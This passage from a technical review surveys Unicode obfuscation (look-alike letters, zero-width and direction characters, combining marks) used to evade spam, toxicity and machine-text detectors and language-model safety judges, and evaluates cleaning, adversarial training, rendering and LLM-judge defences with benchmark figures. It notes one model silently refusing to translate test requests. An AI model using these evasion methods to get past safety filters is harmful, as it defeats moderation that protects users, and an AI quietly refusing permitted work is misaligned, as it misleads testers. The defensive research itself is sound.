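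| Ye and colleagues | no | no | no |

None of these tests combined look-alikes and invisible characters against a classifier that its developers had hardened against each technique separately. The central claim, that a classifier can withstand each one alone but fail when they occur together, therefore rests on the mechanism and indirect evidence. The mechanism is sound within limits, since anyone can check the "invoice" and used-up margin examples by hand. The indirect evidence comes mostly from images, where networks trained against two changes separately lost far more accuracy when both were applied than they would have if the effects were independent.

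A developer can't tell from these results how large the effect is in a real text filter. It could be tens of percentage points, as in some of the image experiments, or close to zero, as with the mixed typos. Wang and colleagues have released their code and data, so someone could get a first estimate with little effort by running the SimpleAI and DeBERTa detectors on texts with ten look-alikes, texts with ten zero-width spaces, and texts with five of each.

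## How far does cleaning the text first solve the problem?

Cleaning that restored every altered message to its original would defeat any combination of techniques, because the classifier would see only the original text. In practice, cleaning nearly achieves this for some hidden characters, but it is far less effective against visible changes, and it damages some ordinary text.

### The steps of a cleaning sequence

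A typical cleaner normalises the text, removes invisible characters, maps look-alikes to ordinary letters and then normalises again. Suppose a message contains the word "café" with a Cyrillic с, a full-width ａ and a zero-width space before the é:

| Step | Characters afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Before cleaning | Cyrillic с, full-width ａ, f, zero-width space, é |
| Normalise with NFKD | Cyrillic с, a, f, zero-width space, e, acute accent |
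| Remove invisible characters | Cyrillic с, a, f, e, acute accent |
| Map look-alikes | c, a, f, e, acute accent |
| Normalise with NFKC | c, a, f, é |

The first normalisation replaces typographic variants and separates letters from their accents, so the look-alike table needs entries only for plain letters. The second rejoins letters and accents, because the classifier was trained on ordinary text, which mostly stores é as a single character.

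### The skeleton procedure of UTS #39

The Unicode Consortium defines a similar procedure, the skeleton, in its standard on spoofing (Unicode Technical Standard 39, or UTS #39). In version 18.0.0, dated 27 August 2026, the core of the procedure has four steps:

1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Remove every character with the property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point, which includes the zero-width space and most other invisible characters.
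3. Replace each remaining character with its representative from the confusables table, or keep it if the table has no entry.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

Before these steps, the full procedure puts the characters in the order a screen would show them, so "teapot" stored backwards after a right-to-left override gets the same skeleton as the ordinary word. For left-to-right display, the standard lets programs skip this reordering if a string has no characters from right-to-left scripts. Skipping it is unsafe for messages, because an override also reverses Latin letters, and the program would be left with "topaet".

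The consortium designed the skeleton for comparing identifiers. A service can reject a new user name if its skeleton matches that of an existing one. The skeleton doesn't have to be readable. The table maps the digit 1 to a lowercase l, for example, so "Gate 11" becomes "Gate ll". This does no harm in a comparison, because both names go through the same change, but a classifier would receive a string that probably wasn't in its training data. The consortium says skeletons are not for display and compares them to hash codes, which programs use only to check whether two items match.

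Skeletons can also change from one version of Unicode to the next. In May, the Unicode Consortium (2026) announced significant revisions to the confusables data for version 18.0. If a cleaner uses that data, an update can change the classifier's input even when the messages and model stay the same, so developers need to repeat their tests after each update.

Library code may also leave steps out. In *confusable detection.rs*, a file from a library for the Rust programming language, the skeleton function applies NFD and then the table, without removing invisible characters. A developer who relied on it to clean text would need a separate step to remove them.

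### Order and idempotence

A cleaner is idempotent if running it a second time changes nothing:

clean(clean(x)) = clean(x)

The cleaner in the "invoice" example fails this test. The Unicode Consortium states that the core of the skeleton procedure is idempotent, although this was not always true with versions of the data before 7.0.

*Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026), a study of detectors of machine-written text, includes a cleaner that isn't idempotent, so a second run can change the text again. The cleaner removes zero-width characters, replaces look-alikes using a table of 47 pairs, and then applies NFKC. Suppose the A in "April" is a mathematical bold capital alpha (U+1D6A8). The table has no entry for that character, so it stays unchanged until NFKC converts it to the ordinary Greek Α (U+0391). That character is in the table, but the table step is already over.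 A second run replaces it with the Latin A.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) also applies its look-alike table before normalising. It describes its cleaner as idempotent, but the cleaner is idempotent only if the table lists accented look-alikes as well as plain ones. Otherwise, a Cyrillic ё would pass through the table unchanged, lose its dots in the next step and come out as a Cyrillic е, which a second run would turn into a Latin e. Normalising with NFKD before the table step fixes both faults.

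An idempotent cleaner can still be wrong. If its table lacks a look-alike, that character remains however many times the cleaner runs. NFKC and the confusables table can also convert the same character differently. paultendo lists 31 such characters, including the old-fashioned long s, which NFKC turns into s and the table turns into f. "Soap" written with a long s becomes "soap" if NFKC runs first and "foap" if the table does. Both results are stable, so running the cleaner again won't expose the error.

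### When cleaning rules out combined evasion

Some cleaners make certain combinations harmless for any classifier, and a developer can prove this without testing the classifier. Suppose a cleaner deletes every invisible character on a list, then replaces look-alikes one at a time without considering the neighbouring characters. Let y be a message altered only with look-alikes, and let x be the same message with listed invisible characters inserted. Deletion gives the same text in both cases, so:

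clean(x) = map(delete(x)) = map(delete(y)) = clean(y)

The classifier receives the same text with or without the invisible characters and returns the same scores, so adding them gains the sender nothing. The cleaner that failed on "invoice" could not guarantee this, because its dictionary rule depended on the surrounding letters and ran before the deletion step.

The proof covers only the characters on the cleaner's lists. If the lists lack one invisible character and one look-alike, a sender can combine those two, and both reach the classifier. Visible changes such as "te4pot" also remain. Cleaning therefore reduces, but does not eliminate, the combinations that the classifier has to withstand.

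### The two-sided study

Shill and Nandi measured how much detection a simple cleaner restores. They took 720 machine-written and 1,440 human texts from RAID, a public benchmark, and made eleven altered copies of each, with one kind of alteration per copy. They ran nine detectors and set each one's threshold so that the detector flagged about 1 per cent of unaltered human texts.

Earlier tests usually altered only the machine-written texts. Shill and Nandi altered the human ones too, since formatting tools can add odd characters to people's own writing. This exposed a serious error in the usual method, which can make an alteration appear to improve detection. For one detector, which scores a text by how probable its words are under a language model, AUC rose from 0.752 to 0.996 when only the machine texts contained zero-width characters. When both kinds of text contained them, AUC was 0.576,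 barely better than guessing, and the detector flagged 98 per cent of the human texts. Across two benchmarks, 39 pairings of a detector and an alteration showed a gain under the usual method, but none kept a significant gain when Shill and Nandi altered both kinds of text. The results above 100 per cent that Wang and colleagues reported may have the same cause.

Shill and Nandi then cleaned the altered texts and scored them again with the same thresholds:

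| Measure | Zero-width characters | Look-alikes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity to the original before cleaning | 0.000 | 0.118 |
| Similarity after cleaning | 0.999 | 0.988 |
| Texts restored exactly | 97% | 31% |
| Detection after cleaning, relative to plain text | 100% | 86–104% |

The similarity measure compares runs of three characters, so a value of zero means the zero-width characters had broken up practically every run. Removing the zero-width characters lowered the probability-based detector's false positive rate from 0.985 to 0.010, its normal level. The 3 per cent of texts that weren't restored exactly already contained characters that NFKC changes.

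The rate of exact restoration for look-alikes is low solely because RAID replaces the capital I with either a Greek or a Cyrillic letter, and the table contains only the Greek one. Most detectors still recovered at least nine tenths of their normal detection rate, so text restored with small errors can be good enough for classification.

Shill and Nandi argue that look-alike and zero-width attacks seem strong in the literature because researchers didn't clean the text first. The argument is convincing for zero-width characters, since deleting them restored all nine detectors to their normal performance. It is weaker for look-alikes, because the table Shill and Nandi use to reverse the substitutions covers the characters in RAID's attack, but it reversed only 61.8 per cent of the substitutions on a second benchmark, DetectRL.

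The argument applies to part of the damage that Wolff and Wolff measured in 2020. All four Cyrillic letters they used are in the 47-pair table, so cleaning would undo those swaps. But their detector's recall also fell to 18 per cent when é replaced e, and neither the table nor NFKC changes é. Cleaning would not correct their misspellings either.

Shill and Nandi never combined look-alikes with invisible characters. Their closest test was DetectRL's look-alike attack, which also replaces words. Cleaning restored only 16 to 91 per cent of normal detection, depending on the detector, because a character table cannot bring back a replaced word. Their cleaner deletes zero-width characters unconditionally and maps letters one at a time, so the proof above applies to it. Adding zero-width characters to RAID's look-alikes should therefore leave detection after cleaning at the 86 to 104 per cent of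 normal it reached with look-alikes alone.

### Cleaning messages and cleaning training data

Developers can clean the messages that a classifier scores, the texts it learns from, or both. Mady and colleagues tested the four possibilities with a detector based on DeBERTa, on 672,000 texts from RAID whose labels they never saw. The table gives recall at a false positive rate of 1 per cent:

| Training texts | Texts to be scored | Recall, all texts | Recall, unaltered texts |
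| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 94.5% | 95.4% |
| Cleaned | Not cleaned | 79.5% | 95.3% |
| Not cleaned | Not cleaned | 93.8% | 97.2% |
| Not cleaned | Cleaned | 96.6% | 97.0% |

Cleaning the training data removed useful examples. RAID contains each text in plain and altered versions. Cleaning made some altered versions identical to the plain one, and deduplication then removed them. This left 1,223 texts from a sample of 1,892 and eliminated every example with look-alike characters, zero-width characters or extra spaces.

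The gap in the second row comes almost entirely from two of RAID's alterations. When nobody cleaned the texts before scoring, a detector trained on cleaned texts caught 11 per cent of texts with look-alike characters and 1 per cent of those with zero-width characters. Training on the original texts raised these figures to 86 and 74 per cent, and cleaning the texts before scoring as well raised both to 97 per cent.

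The last row's 2-point advantage over the first is less certain, because three runs of one configuration that differed only in their random starting point spanned almost 11 points. Most of the advantage also appears on unaltered texts, so it may come from more training data rather than greater resistance to altered characters. A stronger reason to keep the altered examples is that no cleaner catches every altered character. For those it misses, the second and third rows apply, where the choice of training data made a difference of 14 points.

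Mady and colleagues also tested Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that needs no training on labelled texts. Cleaning raised its AUC from 0.604 to 0.875 on texts with zero-width characters and from 0.683 to 0.873 on texts with look-alikes. Cleaning barely changed the results for the other alterations. All these experiments used English texts, each with a single kind of alteration.

### What cleaning leaves behind

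An older study from Meta shows where cleaning stops working. Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov (2022), in *Adversarial Text Normalization*, built a cleaner from string-matching rules and placed it before five hate-speech classifiers. The classifiers had already trained on examples that people wrote to mislead them. These are their average scores on a test set of 4,120 texts:

| Alteration | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
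| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.1% | 74.2% |
| Zero-width characters | 46.5% | 74.3% |
| Decorative fonts | 49.9% | 73.6% |
| Unicode look-alikes | 55.5% | 73.5% |
| Inserted punctuation | 48.5% | 57.9% |
| Inserted spaces | 48.3% | 51.7% |
| Keyboard look-alikes, such as @ for a | 53.9% | 54.2% |
| Typing errors | 59.6% | 59.6% |

The cleaner repaired almost all the damage from hidden characters and styled letters. It repaired a little over a third of the damage from inserted punctuation, about an eighth of the damage from inserted spaces, and almost none of the damage from keyboard look-alikes and typing errors. Visible changes are hard to undo because the characters involved also have ordinary uses. A rule that turns "4" into "a" would repair "te4pot" but would also turn "4 pm" into "a pm". A spelling corrector could avoid that mistake, but it might change names, slang and dialect.

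Bitton and colleagues also asked security specialists to write texts that would get past the classifiers. The specialists had the cleaner's code for the second half of the session. The average score on their 98 texts was 39.5 per cent without cleaning and 41.3 per cent with it, an improvement of about two texts. The specialists relied heavily on keyboard look-alikes and misspellings. This result gives little support to Bitton and colleagues' conclusion that the cleaner helps enough even against people who adapt to it.

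Deleting a control character doesn't always recover the text a reader would see. If "teapot" is stored backwards behind a right-to-left override, a cleaner that deletes the override passes "topaet" to the classifier. If the stored text is "teax", a backspace and "pot", deleting the backspace leaves "teaxpot". In both cases the cleaner has to apply the control character's effect before removing it.

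### The cost to ordinary text

A bigger table repairs more look-alikes but also alters more harmless text. Shill and Nandi compared their table with the full list from UTS #39, counting only the entries that lead to an ASCII character:

| Table | Pairs | Swaps reversed, RAID | Swaps reversed, DetectRL | Plain texts altered, RAID | Plain texts altered, DetectRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
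| Small | 47 | 99.3% | 61.8% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Full | 1,861 | 99.9% | 98.0% | 15.3% | 2.0% |

The full table increased false positives on plain human text for four of the nine detectors, while the small table increased them for none. Shill and Nandi recommend a table that matches the attacks an operator expects. But a sender can choose characters the operator didn't expect, and DetectRL's figures show how quickly a small table can become inadequate.

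Both benchmarks are in English, so they understate the harm cleaning does to other languages. The Russian word for juice, "сок", is written entirely in Cyrillic, but the small table replaces only its first two letters with Latin ones. A classifier that knows Russian then receives a word in mixed alphabets, as it would in a look-alike attack. Mady and colleagues' cleaner also removes accents and every joiner, so it would reduce the Vietnamese words "má", "mà" and "mạ" to "ma" and misspell Persian words that need a non-joiner.

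A cleaner can avoid much of this harm by considering context, for example by replacing look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets. That rule leaves "сок" intact but also misses "ѕсоре", the all-Cyrillic imitation of "scope". Such rules depend on neighbouring characters, so the cleaner has to remove invisible characters first, as in the "invoice" example. Otherwise a zero-width space could separate the Latin and Cyrillic parts of a word, and neither part would mix alphabets.

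A developer could keep joiners in the contexts where UTS #39 permits them in identifiers and delete the rest, but the rules still need testing on real messages. Version 17.0 of the standard, which the Unicode Consortium published in 2025, allowed certain marks between the non-joiner and the next letter, but version 18.0 doesn't. The stricter rule may suit user names better than running text.

### Deleting or flagging

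Deleting a suspicious character also destroys evidence that someone may have tampered with the text. How much this matters depends on the character. Suppose that 10 per cent of messages are spam, that tag characters occur in 2 per cent of spam and 0.01 per cent of other mail, and that non-joiners occur in 1 per cent of both. (These figures are invented.) The share of spam among messages with a tag character is then:

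(0.10 × 0.02) / (0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.0001) ≈ 96%

Among messages with a non-joiner, it is still 10 per cent, so finding a non-joiner says nothing about whether a message is spam. The two treatments therefore suit different cases:

| Text | If the system only deletes | If the system flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spam with tag characters | recovers the words but loses a strong clue | catches the message |
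| Persian message with non-joiners | misspells some words | wrongly flags the message |
| Student's essay with stray zero-width spaces | restores the essay | may wrongly accuse the student |

A system can give the classifier the cleaned text and keep a separate record of what the cleaner changed. Shill and Nandi describe a 2025 detector by Sai Teja and colleagues that uses the difference between the original and cleaned text as one of its inputs. The record could list each changed character's type, position and surrounding script, so that a tag character inside an English word counts as evidence of obfuscation but a non-joiner inside a Persian word doesn't.

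Another option is to score both the uncleaned and the cleaned text and use the higher score. An alteration that the cleaner undoes then can't lower a message's score below that of the cleaned text. However, a message is now flagged if either version scores high enough, which can produce a very high false positive rate if the classifier reacts to the characters themselves. The probability-based detector in Shill and Nandi's study would flag 98 per cent of human texts that contain zero-width characters on the uncleaned version alone.

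## Do training, rendered text or large language models close the gap?

Cleaning the text depends on lists of characters and can't safely undo visible changes. Three other defences don't need these lists: training the classifier on altered texts, giving it an image of the text, and using a large language model to classify the text. Only the image-based defence has a guarantee about combined changes, and that guarantee doesn't cover visible ones.

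### How adversarial training works

If x̃ is an altered copy of a text x with label c, adversarial training adjusts the classifier to reduce this sum over all the texts:

loss(x, c) + loss(x̃, c)

The loss is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability, so the sum is low only if the classifier gets both copies right.

Developers can prepare the altered copies in advance or have a program produce new ones as the classifier improves. In *Iron Sharpens Iron*, Li and colleagues used a program that searches for damaging word replacements:

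1. It estimates how much each word matters to the detector, with the help of a separate model whose internals it can inspect.
2. It proposes replacements of the same part of speech for the most important words.
3. It makes the replacements one at a time until the detector labels the text human or no important words remain.
4. It puts back each original word in turn and leaves it there if the text still gets past the detector.

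The search program and the detector both learn at every training step, so the examples get harder as the detector gets better. Although the training didn't include paraphrasing, paraphrased texts got past the resulting detector 3.5 per cent of the time, compared with 34.1 per cent for a detector trained on a fixed set of altered texts.

Li and colleagues also trained detectors on a single kind of alteration. The table gives the share of previously caught machine-written texts that got past each detector. "Mixed edits" are the look-alikes, formatting characters and changes of capitalisation from their combined attack:

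| Attack | Ordinary training | Trained on mixed edits | Trained on paraphrases | Trained against the search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed edits | 34.7% | 4.6% | 32.3% | 8.9% |
| Paraphrasing | 70.6% | 54.7% | 6.3% | 3.5% |
| Some words replaced with foreign ones | 50.6% | 38.4% | 34.1% | 1.1% |
| Emojis inserted while the text is generated, then removed | 32.2% | 46.6% | 44.2% | 0.5% |
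| A published synonym search | 72.3% | 70.8% | 70.0% | 6.1% |
| The search used in training | 96.6% | 87.1% | 84.3% | 46.1% |

Training on one fixed kind of alteration protected the detector mainly against that kind, and it made the emoji attack more successful. Training against the search protected the detector much more widely, but the search still succeeded on 46 per cent of texts. The low figures higher up in the last column come mostly from attacks that don't adapt to the detector, so they are a poor guide to how it would perform against someone who keeps trying.

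### Attacks absent from training

Look-alikes seem unusually hard to resist without training on them. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, left some attacks out of a spam detector's training and measured how far it fell behind a detector trained on all of them. The gap was at most 2.3 points when the training had included similar attacks, but 4.0 points for reordering and 19.8 points for look-alikes. One plausible reason is that most misspellings break a word into pieces made of familiar letters, while look-alikes introduce tokens that rarely appear in the model's training data.

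Even training on look-alikes may not be enough. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) describes a competition to detect machine-written text in which teams had access to the code for the attacks. Look-alikes were the hardest attack to defend against, at 49.2 per cent, followed by paraphrasing at 60.6 per cent. The organisers say that models still struggle with look-alikes unless a program normalises the text first. The two winning teams detected 97.7 per cent of machine-written texts overall, so detectors can handle the attack with the right preparation.

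Training on some alterations prepares a model for others. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017), translation models trained on randomly scrambled words could also translate words with two letters swapped, but models trained on swaps couldn't translate scrambled words. A swap is a mild form of scrambling, so training on scrambled words also covered swaps. Look-alikes and invisible characters are not related in this way.

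### A test of two techniques and their combination

Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, tested two techniques separately and together on the same classifiers. The character changes were scrambling, look-alikes and near-misspellings, with one change per abusive word. The distractors were harmless phrases copied from the comment and added at its end. One classifier was based on BERT. The other used a "denoising" model, which learns to restore altered words from their characters and context. The last column is the recall one would expect if the techniques acted independently:

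| Classifier and texts | Plain | Character changes | Distractors | Both | Both, if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, Wikipedia comments | 91.4% | 60.8% | 88.2% | 60.4% | 58.7% |
| BERT, tweets | 72.1% | 31.3% | 65.0% | 34.2% | 28.2% |
| Denoising, Wikipedia comments | 89.4% | 64.2% | 81.0% | 59.7% | 58.2% |
| Denoising, tweets | 74.2% | 35.4% | 70.8% | 38.8% | 33.8% |

Recall under the combination was 2 to 6 points above the prediction in every row, so the two techniques did slightly less damage together than they would if their effects were independent. On tweets, the character changes did more damage alone than with distractors added. The tweet figures are uncertain because the test set has only 860 tweets, about a third of them offensive.

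This is direct evidence from text that combining techniques doesn't always produce a harmful interaction. It doesn't test combined evasion, because character changes alone already defeated these classifiers. Distractors also leave the abusive words intact, so unlike invisible characters, they can't break up the last familiar piece of a word.

Training on both techniques together raised BERT's recall on combined Wikipedia comments from 60.4 to 76.5 per cent. Recall on plain comments fell by only one point, but precision, the share of flagged comments that are really toxic, fell from about 55 to 51 per cent, calculated from the published scores. Kurita and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on each technique, but they tested each one only on the technique it was trained on. The translation study trained its models on mixtures of noise and tested them on one kind at a time. Neither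 study trained a model on the techniques separately and then tested it on the combination, so neither can show whether such training protects against combined obfuscation.

### Why a picture hides the tricks

A classifier that works from a picture of the text receives what a reader sees. The system first draws the message in a fixed font. It can then use optical character recognition (OCR) to turn the picture back into text for an ordinary classifier, or pass the picture directly to an image model.

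A zero-width space normally adds nothing to the picture, and a Cyrillic а adds the same shape as a Latin a if the font draws them alike. A direction control has already had its effect by the time the letters are in place. All 512 sequences that most fonts display as "teapot" therefore become one picture. In general:

if picture(x) = picture(y), then classify(picture(x)) = classify(picture(y))

This holds for any number of hidden changes, in any combination and order, and does not require a list of characters. Adversarial training, however extensive, provides no equivalent proof.

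The guarantee depends on how the program draws the text. If its font gives the Cyrillic letter a slightly different shape, the pictures differ. A zero-width space also allows a line break, so it can move half of a word to the next line. Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023), in *When Vision Fails*, add that image models need pictures of a fixed size, so a program has to divide a long message among several. A cut through a word or letter can cause errors unrelated to obfuscation.

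### Small marks, large errors

Combining marks do change the picture, and that is the weakness that Boucher and colleagues tested. Some of the same researchers had earlier proposed OCR as a general defence in *Bad Characters*. They now used an automated search to choose up to five marks and their positions in each text. The search needed only the model's output, and it produced 500 altered texts for each number of marks:

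| System | What it reads | Score on plain text | Score with five marks | Relative drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic-comment classifier | text from OCR | 87.6 | 31.8 | 63.7% |
| English–French translation | text from OCR | 60.9 | 24.2 | 60.3% |
| German–English translation | pictures | 57.9 | 24.5 | 57.7% |
| Question answering with CANINE | code points | 67.6 | 5.0 | 92.6% |

The toxic-comment score is the percentage of correct labels, while the others measure the quality of a translation or an answer. With just two marks, the classifier was right less than half the time. CANINE had the largest drop, but it is a language model that processes code points instead of tokens or pictures, so its result is evidence about processing characters one by one. The systems that depend on pictures lost 58 to 64 per cent.

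People had little trouble with the same texts. Boucher and colleagues recruited 200 people online and kept 194 responses. The participants retyped short marked sentences, leaving out the marks, with 93 to 98 per cent accuracy, and judged whether 12 altered sentences were toxic. On the six sentences the classifier had mislabelled, 94 to 99 per cent of participants answered correctly. No group read the sentences without marks, so the study can't measure a small loss of understanding. It also didn't test whether people noticed the marks, which are much easier to see than a zero-width space.

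Boucher and colleagues recommend deleting combining marks before rendering the text, and they say this fully removes the weakness. Their rule covers the 112 code points from U+0300 to U+036F, which include all the marks they used in the attack. But they count 256 combining marks of this kind in Unicode, so a sender could choose marks outside that range.

The deletion rule can also fail if a system applies NFC first. In "teạpot", NFC joins the a and the dot below into the single letter ạ (U+1EA1), so there is no separate mark to delete and the dot still appears in the picture. Applying NFD before the deletion fixes this, but the rule still harms Vietnamese and other languages in which marks distinguish words. For these languages, Boucher and colleagues suggest adversarial training instead.

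### Language models as judges

Developers can also describe a policy to a general-purpose language model and ask it to judge each message. Such a model isn't limited to a particular list of alterations, and it can use context to work out a damaged word. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and three versions of GLM) with two purpose-built safety classifiers and with Jev, a judge that gives probabilities as answers to fixed questions and writes no text. The paper is by a different team from *Iron Sharpens Iron*.

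To test filters for harmful requests, the researchers rewrote 100 requests in another language or encoding. Translation into Chinese got 8 to 14 per cent of previously blocked requests past the language models and Jev, with no clear difference between them. Jev let through none of the requests with look-alikes, but up to 10 per cent with other encodings. The paper discusses no results for look-alikes combined with invisible characters.

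These results also don't show whether language models handle obfuscated text better than purpose-built classifiers do, because the two classifiers weren't tested on this task. Both kinds of system were tested on detecting phishing in unaltered emails. The language models caught 61 to 81 per cent of phishing emails and wrongly flagged at most 1 per cent of legitimate ones. Llama Guard 3, a classifier that Meta built to detect harmful content, caught 52 per cent and wrongly flagged 10 per cent. A classifier trained on phishing would have been a fairer comparison.

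Even without an attack, the language-model judges' decisions changed in 4.8 to 8.6 per cent of cases when Li, Huang and colleagues sent the same request again, compared with 1 per cent for Jev. If a tester sends a plain and an altered message only once each, a change of label may therefore be unrelated to the alteration. Sending both messages several times gives a better estimate of the alteration's effect.

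An error in preparing the test can be just as misleading. In the first run of the translation test, the model silently refused to translate 43 per cent of the requests. This produced a large apparent difference between Jev and the language models, but the difference disappeared once every request had been translated.

### Recovering a word and judging it

A model can work out that "te4pot" means "teapot" and still give the message the wrong label. It can also give the right label without recovering the word, perhaps because the rest of the message is enough or because odd characters look suspicious. A tester can ask for the restored text and the label in separate calls, so that one answer doesn't influence the other:

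| Word recovered | Label correct | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | the alteration had little effect |
| yes | no | the model could read the word but misjudged the message |
| no | yes | other evidence determined the label |
| no | no | the alteration probably hid the evidence |

If a judge labels altered messages correctly without recovering their words, it also needs to be tested on harmless messages with the same alterations, because it may only be flagging unusual characters. This could explain Jev's perfect result on look-alikes. Jev wrongly flagged 27 per cent of harmless requests even without alterations, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for the language models. Those requests deliberately resembled harmful ones, so the rates for ordinary messages are probably lower.

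Recovering the original text can be a separate task. *BitAbuse* (2025), a dataset of altered phishing texts, compares five ways of doing this, including OCR on each character separately and a version of BERT that infers characters from their context. In one published example, the BERT model completely restored a sentence containing both Greek look-alikes and accented letters. This is encouraging for combinations, but one example does not show how often the method succeeds.

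Large language models don't always handle such text correctly. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) claims that look-alike characters in homework questions can mislead all modern language models. A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model misread a symbol or made a mistake in its reasoning. One wrong symbol also matters more in homework than in spam filtering, because it can change the answer, while a spam message usually contains several clues.

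### Time and cost

In Li, Huang and colleagues' comparison, the language models took a median of 3.9 to 23.9 seconds per decision, and Jev took 0.7 seconds. The delay matters less for mail than for live chat, but a large service still has to handle many messages at once. At the spam campaign's peak of 2.3 million messages a day, a language model that took 3.9 seconds would have about 104 requests in progress at any moment:

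2,300,000 × 3.9 / 86,400 ≈ 104

The number is about 636 at 23.9 seconds and 19 at 0.7 seconds. The vendor charges 4.2 cents per million input tokens for Jev. If each message and the questions about it came to 500 tokens in total, judging 2.3 million messages would cost about $48. The paper gives no comparable prices for the language models.

### Using them together

Rendering the text as an image first reduces the number of combinations that a trained classifier has to withstand. Six techniques (look-alikes, invisible characters, direction controls, combining marks, digits for letters, and spaces between letters) can be used alone or together in 2⁶ − 1 = 63 ways. A faithful image undoes look-alikes, invisible characters and direction controls, which leaves 7 ways. Deleting the combining marks leaves 3: digits, spaces, or both. A developer can include all three in the training data. The training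 examples have to keep their alterations, because Mady and colleagues found that cleaning the training data removed the examples that taught the detector to resist them.

Few services can afford to send every message to a language model, so they need a rule for choosing which ones to send. Sending only messages with uncertain scores is risky. In Creanga and Dinu's look-alike test, nearly all scores appeared to be close to 0 or 1, so this rule would probably have missed the texts that evaded the detector. A better rule for hidden characters is to run OCR on an image of the message and send the message if the result differs from the stored text. This would also select Persian messages with non-joiners, but they would get a second check instead of being wrongly blocked. It wouldn't select "te4pot", because the OCR result would match what the sender typed.

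Salman and colleagues had several spam detectors vote, using different designs and tokenisers and including one detector that was adversarially trained. Their "minority" rule, under which a few detectors are enough to flag a message, substantially improved resistance to both visible and hidden changes. It also raised the false positive rate in the settings with the highest recall, so they recommend different settings for banking messages and one-time passcodes than for marketing-heavy traffic.

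When combining classifiers raises recall, part of the gain can come from flagging more comments overall. Kurita and colleagues averaged the scores of their BERT and denoising classifiers. At first, both had learned to label comments from unaltered examples only, although the denoising model had already been trained to restore altered words. On Wikipedia comments with combined obfuscation, recall rose from 60 per cent for BERT alone to 73 per cent, but precision fell from about 59 to 50 per cent, so the pair also flagged more comments wrongly. After both classifiers had trained on combined obfuscation, averaging raised recall from 77 to 80 per cent with no loss of precision.

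A message still gets through if the same alteration works against every layer. Replacing "teapot" with "te4 p0t" changes the stored text and its rendered image in the same way, so neither cleaning the text nor rendering it restores the word. Detection then depends on the trained classifier or the language model recognising the altered word, and neither is guaranteed to do so.

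## What do existing test suites cover?

A developer who wants to know whether a defence misses combined alterations can start with a public test suite, but most suites apply one technique at a time. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, and Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *DetectRL*, test detectors of machine-written text. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SinoGlyphBench*, and Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarmBench*, test language models that moderate Chinese posts. (The SinoGlyphBench team is not the one that wrote *Stumbling Blocks*.)

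| | RAID | DetectRL | SinoGlyphBench | EvoHarmBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Techniques | eleven, including look-alikes and zero-width spaces | typing errors, look-alikes, replaced words, paraphrases and others | Chinese characters split into parts or imitated in other scripts | any rewriting that a language model proposes |
| Combinations | none | some, without separate results | none added | possible, without separate results |
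| Order of techniques | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Strength | one fixed rate per technique | no results by strength | depends on which part of the text changes | up to twelve rounds of revision |
| Cleaning before scoring | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Altered harmless text | included, but without a false positive rate of its own | yes | yes | no |
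| Can people still read it? | the researchers looked through the data | no reader test in the main results | two people identified single characters | a language model judges, with a human check on a sample |

Other work fills some of these gaps, but never all of them for the same texts. Shill and Nandi's two-sided study used RAID's alterations and added both cleaning and altered human-written texts. NoisyHate had crowd workers check every sentence. CARBEN varies the order of changes, but only on images.

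### RAID applies eleven alterations separately

Dugan and colleagues assume a sender who has one attempt and knows nothing about the detector. Their eleven alterations therefore follow fixed rules and do not change in response to the detector's score. The alterations are look-alike characters, zero-width spaces, British spelling, missing articles, extra paragraph breaks, changed capitals, extra spaces, changed digits, misspellings, synonyms and paraphrasing.

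The size of the dataset confirms that RAID contains no combinations. It has 509,014 machine-written and 14,971 human texts before any alteration, and 6,287,820 texts in all:

(509,014 + 14,971) × 12 = 6,287,820

Each text therefore appears in twelve versions, one plain and eleven with a single alteration, which leaves no room for a version with two.

Each alteration also comes in only one strength. The look-alike version replaces every letter for which the researchers had a look-alike, or roughly two fifths of the letters in ordinary English. The zero-width version inserts invisible characters throughout the text. The two versions have different edit budgets, so a tester can't use them to compare the techniques at an equal number of edits.

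Dugan and colleagues set each detector's threshold to give a false positive rate of 5 per cent on human text and then measured recall on machine text. These are the results for five of the twelve detectors:

| Detector | Plain | Look-alikes | Zero-width spaces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 text, smaller | 59.1% | 7.6% | 99.9% |
| RoBERTa trained on ChatGPT answers | 44.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
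| Binoculars | 79.6% | 37.7% | 99.1% |
| RADAR | 70.9% | 59.3% | 82.2% |
| GPTZero | 66.5% | 66.2% | 66.2% |

Binoculars judges a text by its probability under two similar language models, RADAR was trained against a paraphrasing program, and GPTZero is a commercial service that the researchers queried in January 2024. The figures are too old to describe current services, but they show how differently the same two techniques can affect detectors.

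The second detector in the table, SimpleAI's, withstood look-alikes and zero-width spaces in *Stumbling Blocks*, which made only a few edits per text. It caught nothing in RAID, which changes every letter it can. Some of the difference may come from the metrics, since *Stumbling Blocks* reported AUC and RAID reports recall at a fixed threshold. Still, because either technique alone defeats the detector at RAID's strength, it can only be a candidate for combined evasion at low strength.

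The 99.9 per cent in the first row is not evidence of resistance because, as Dugan and colleagues note, zero-width spaces seem to make detectors give every text the same label. They set the threshold from a single false positive rate for human text, so we can't tell from their results how many human texts with zero-width spaces the detector would also flag. In Shill and Nandi's study, one detector flagged nearly all such texts.

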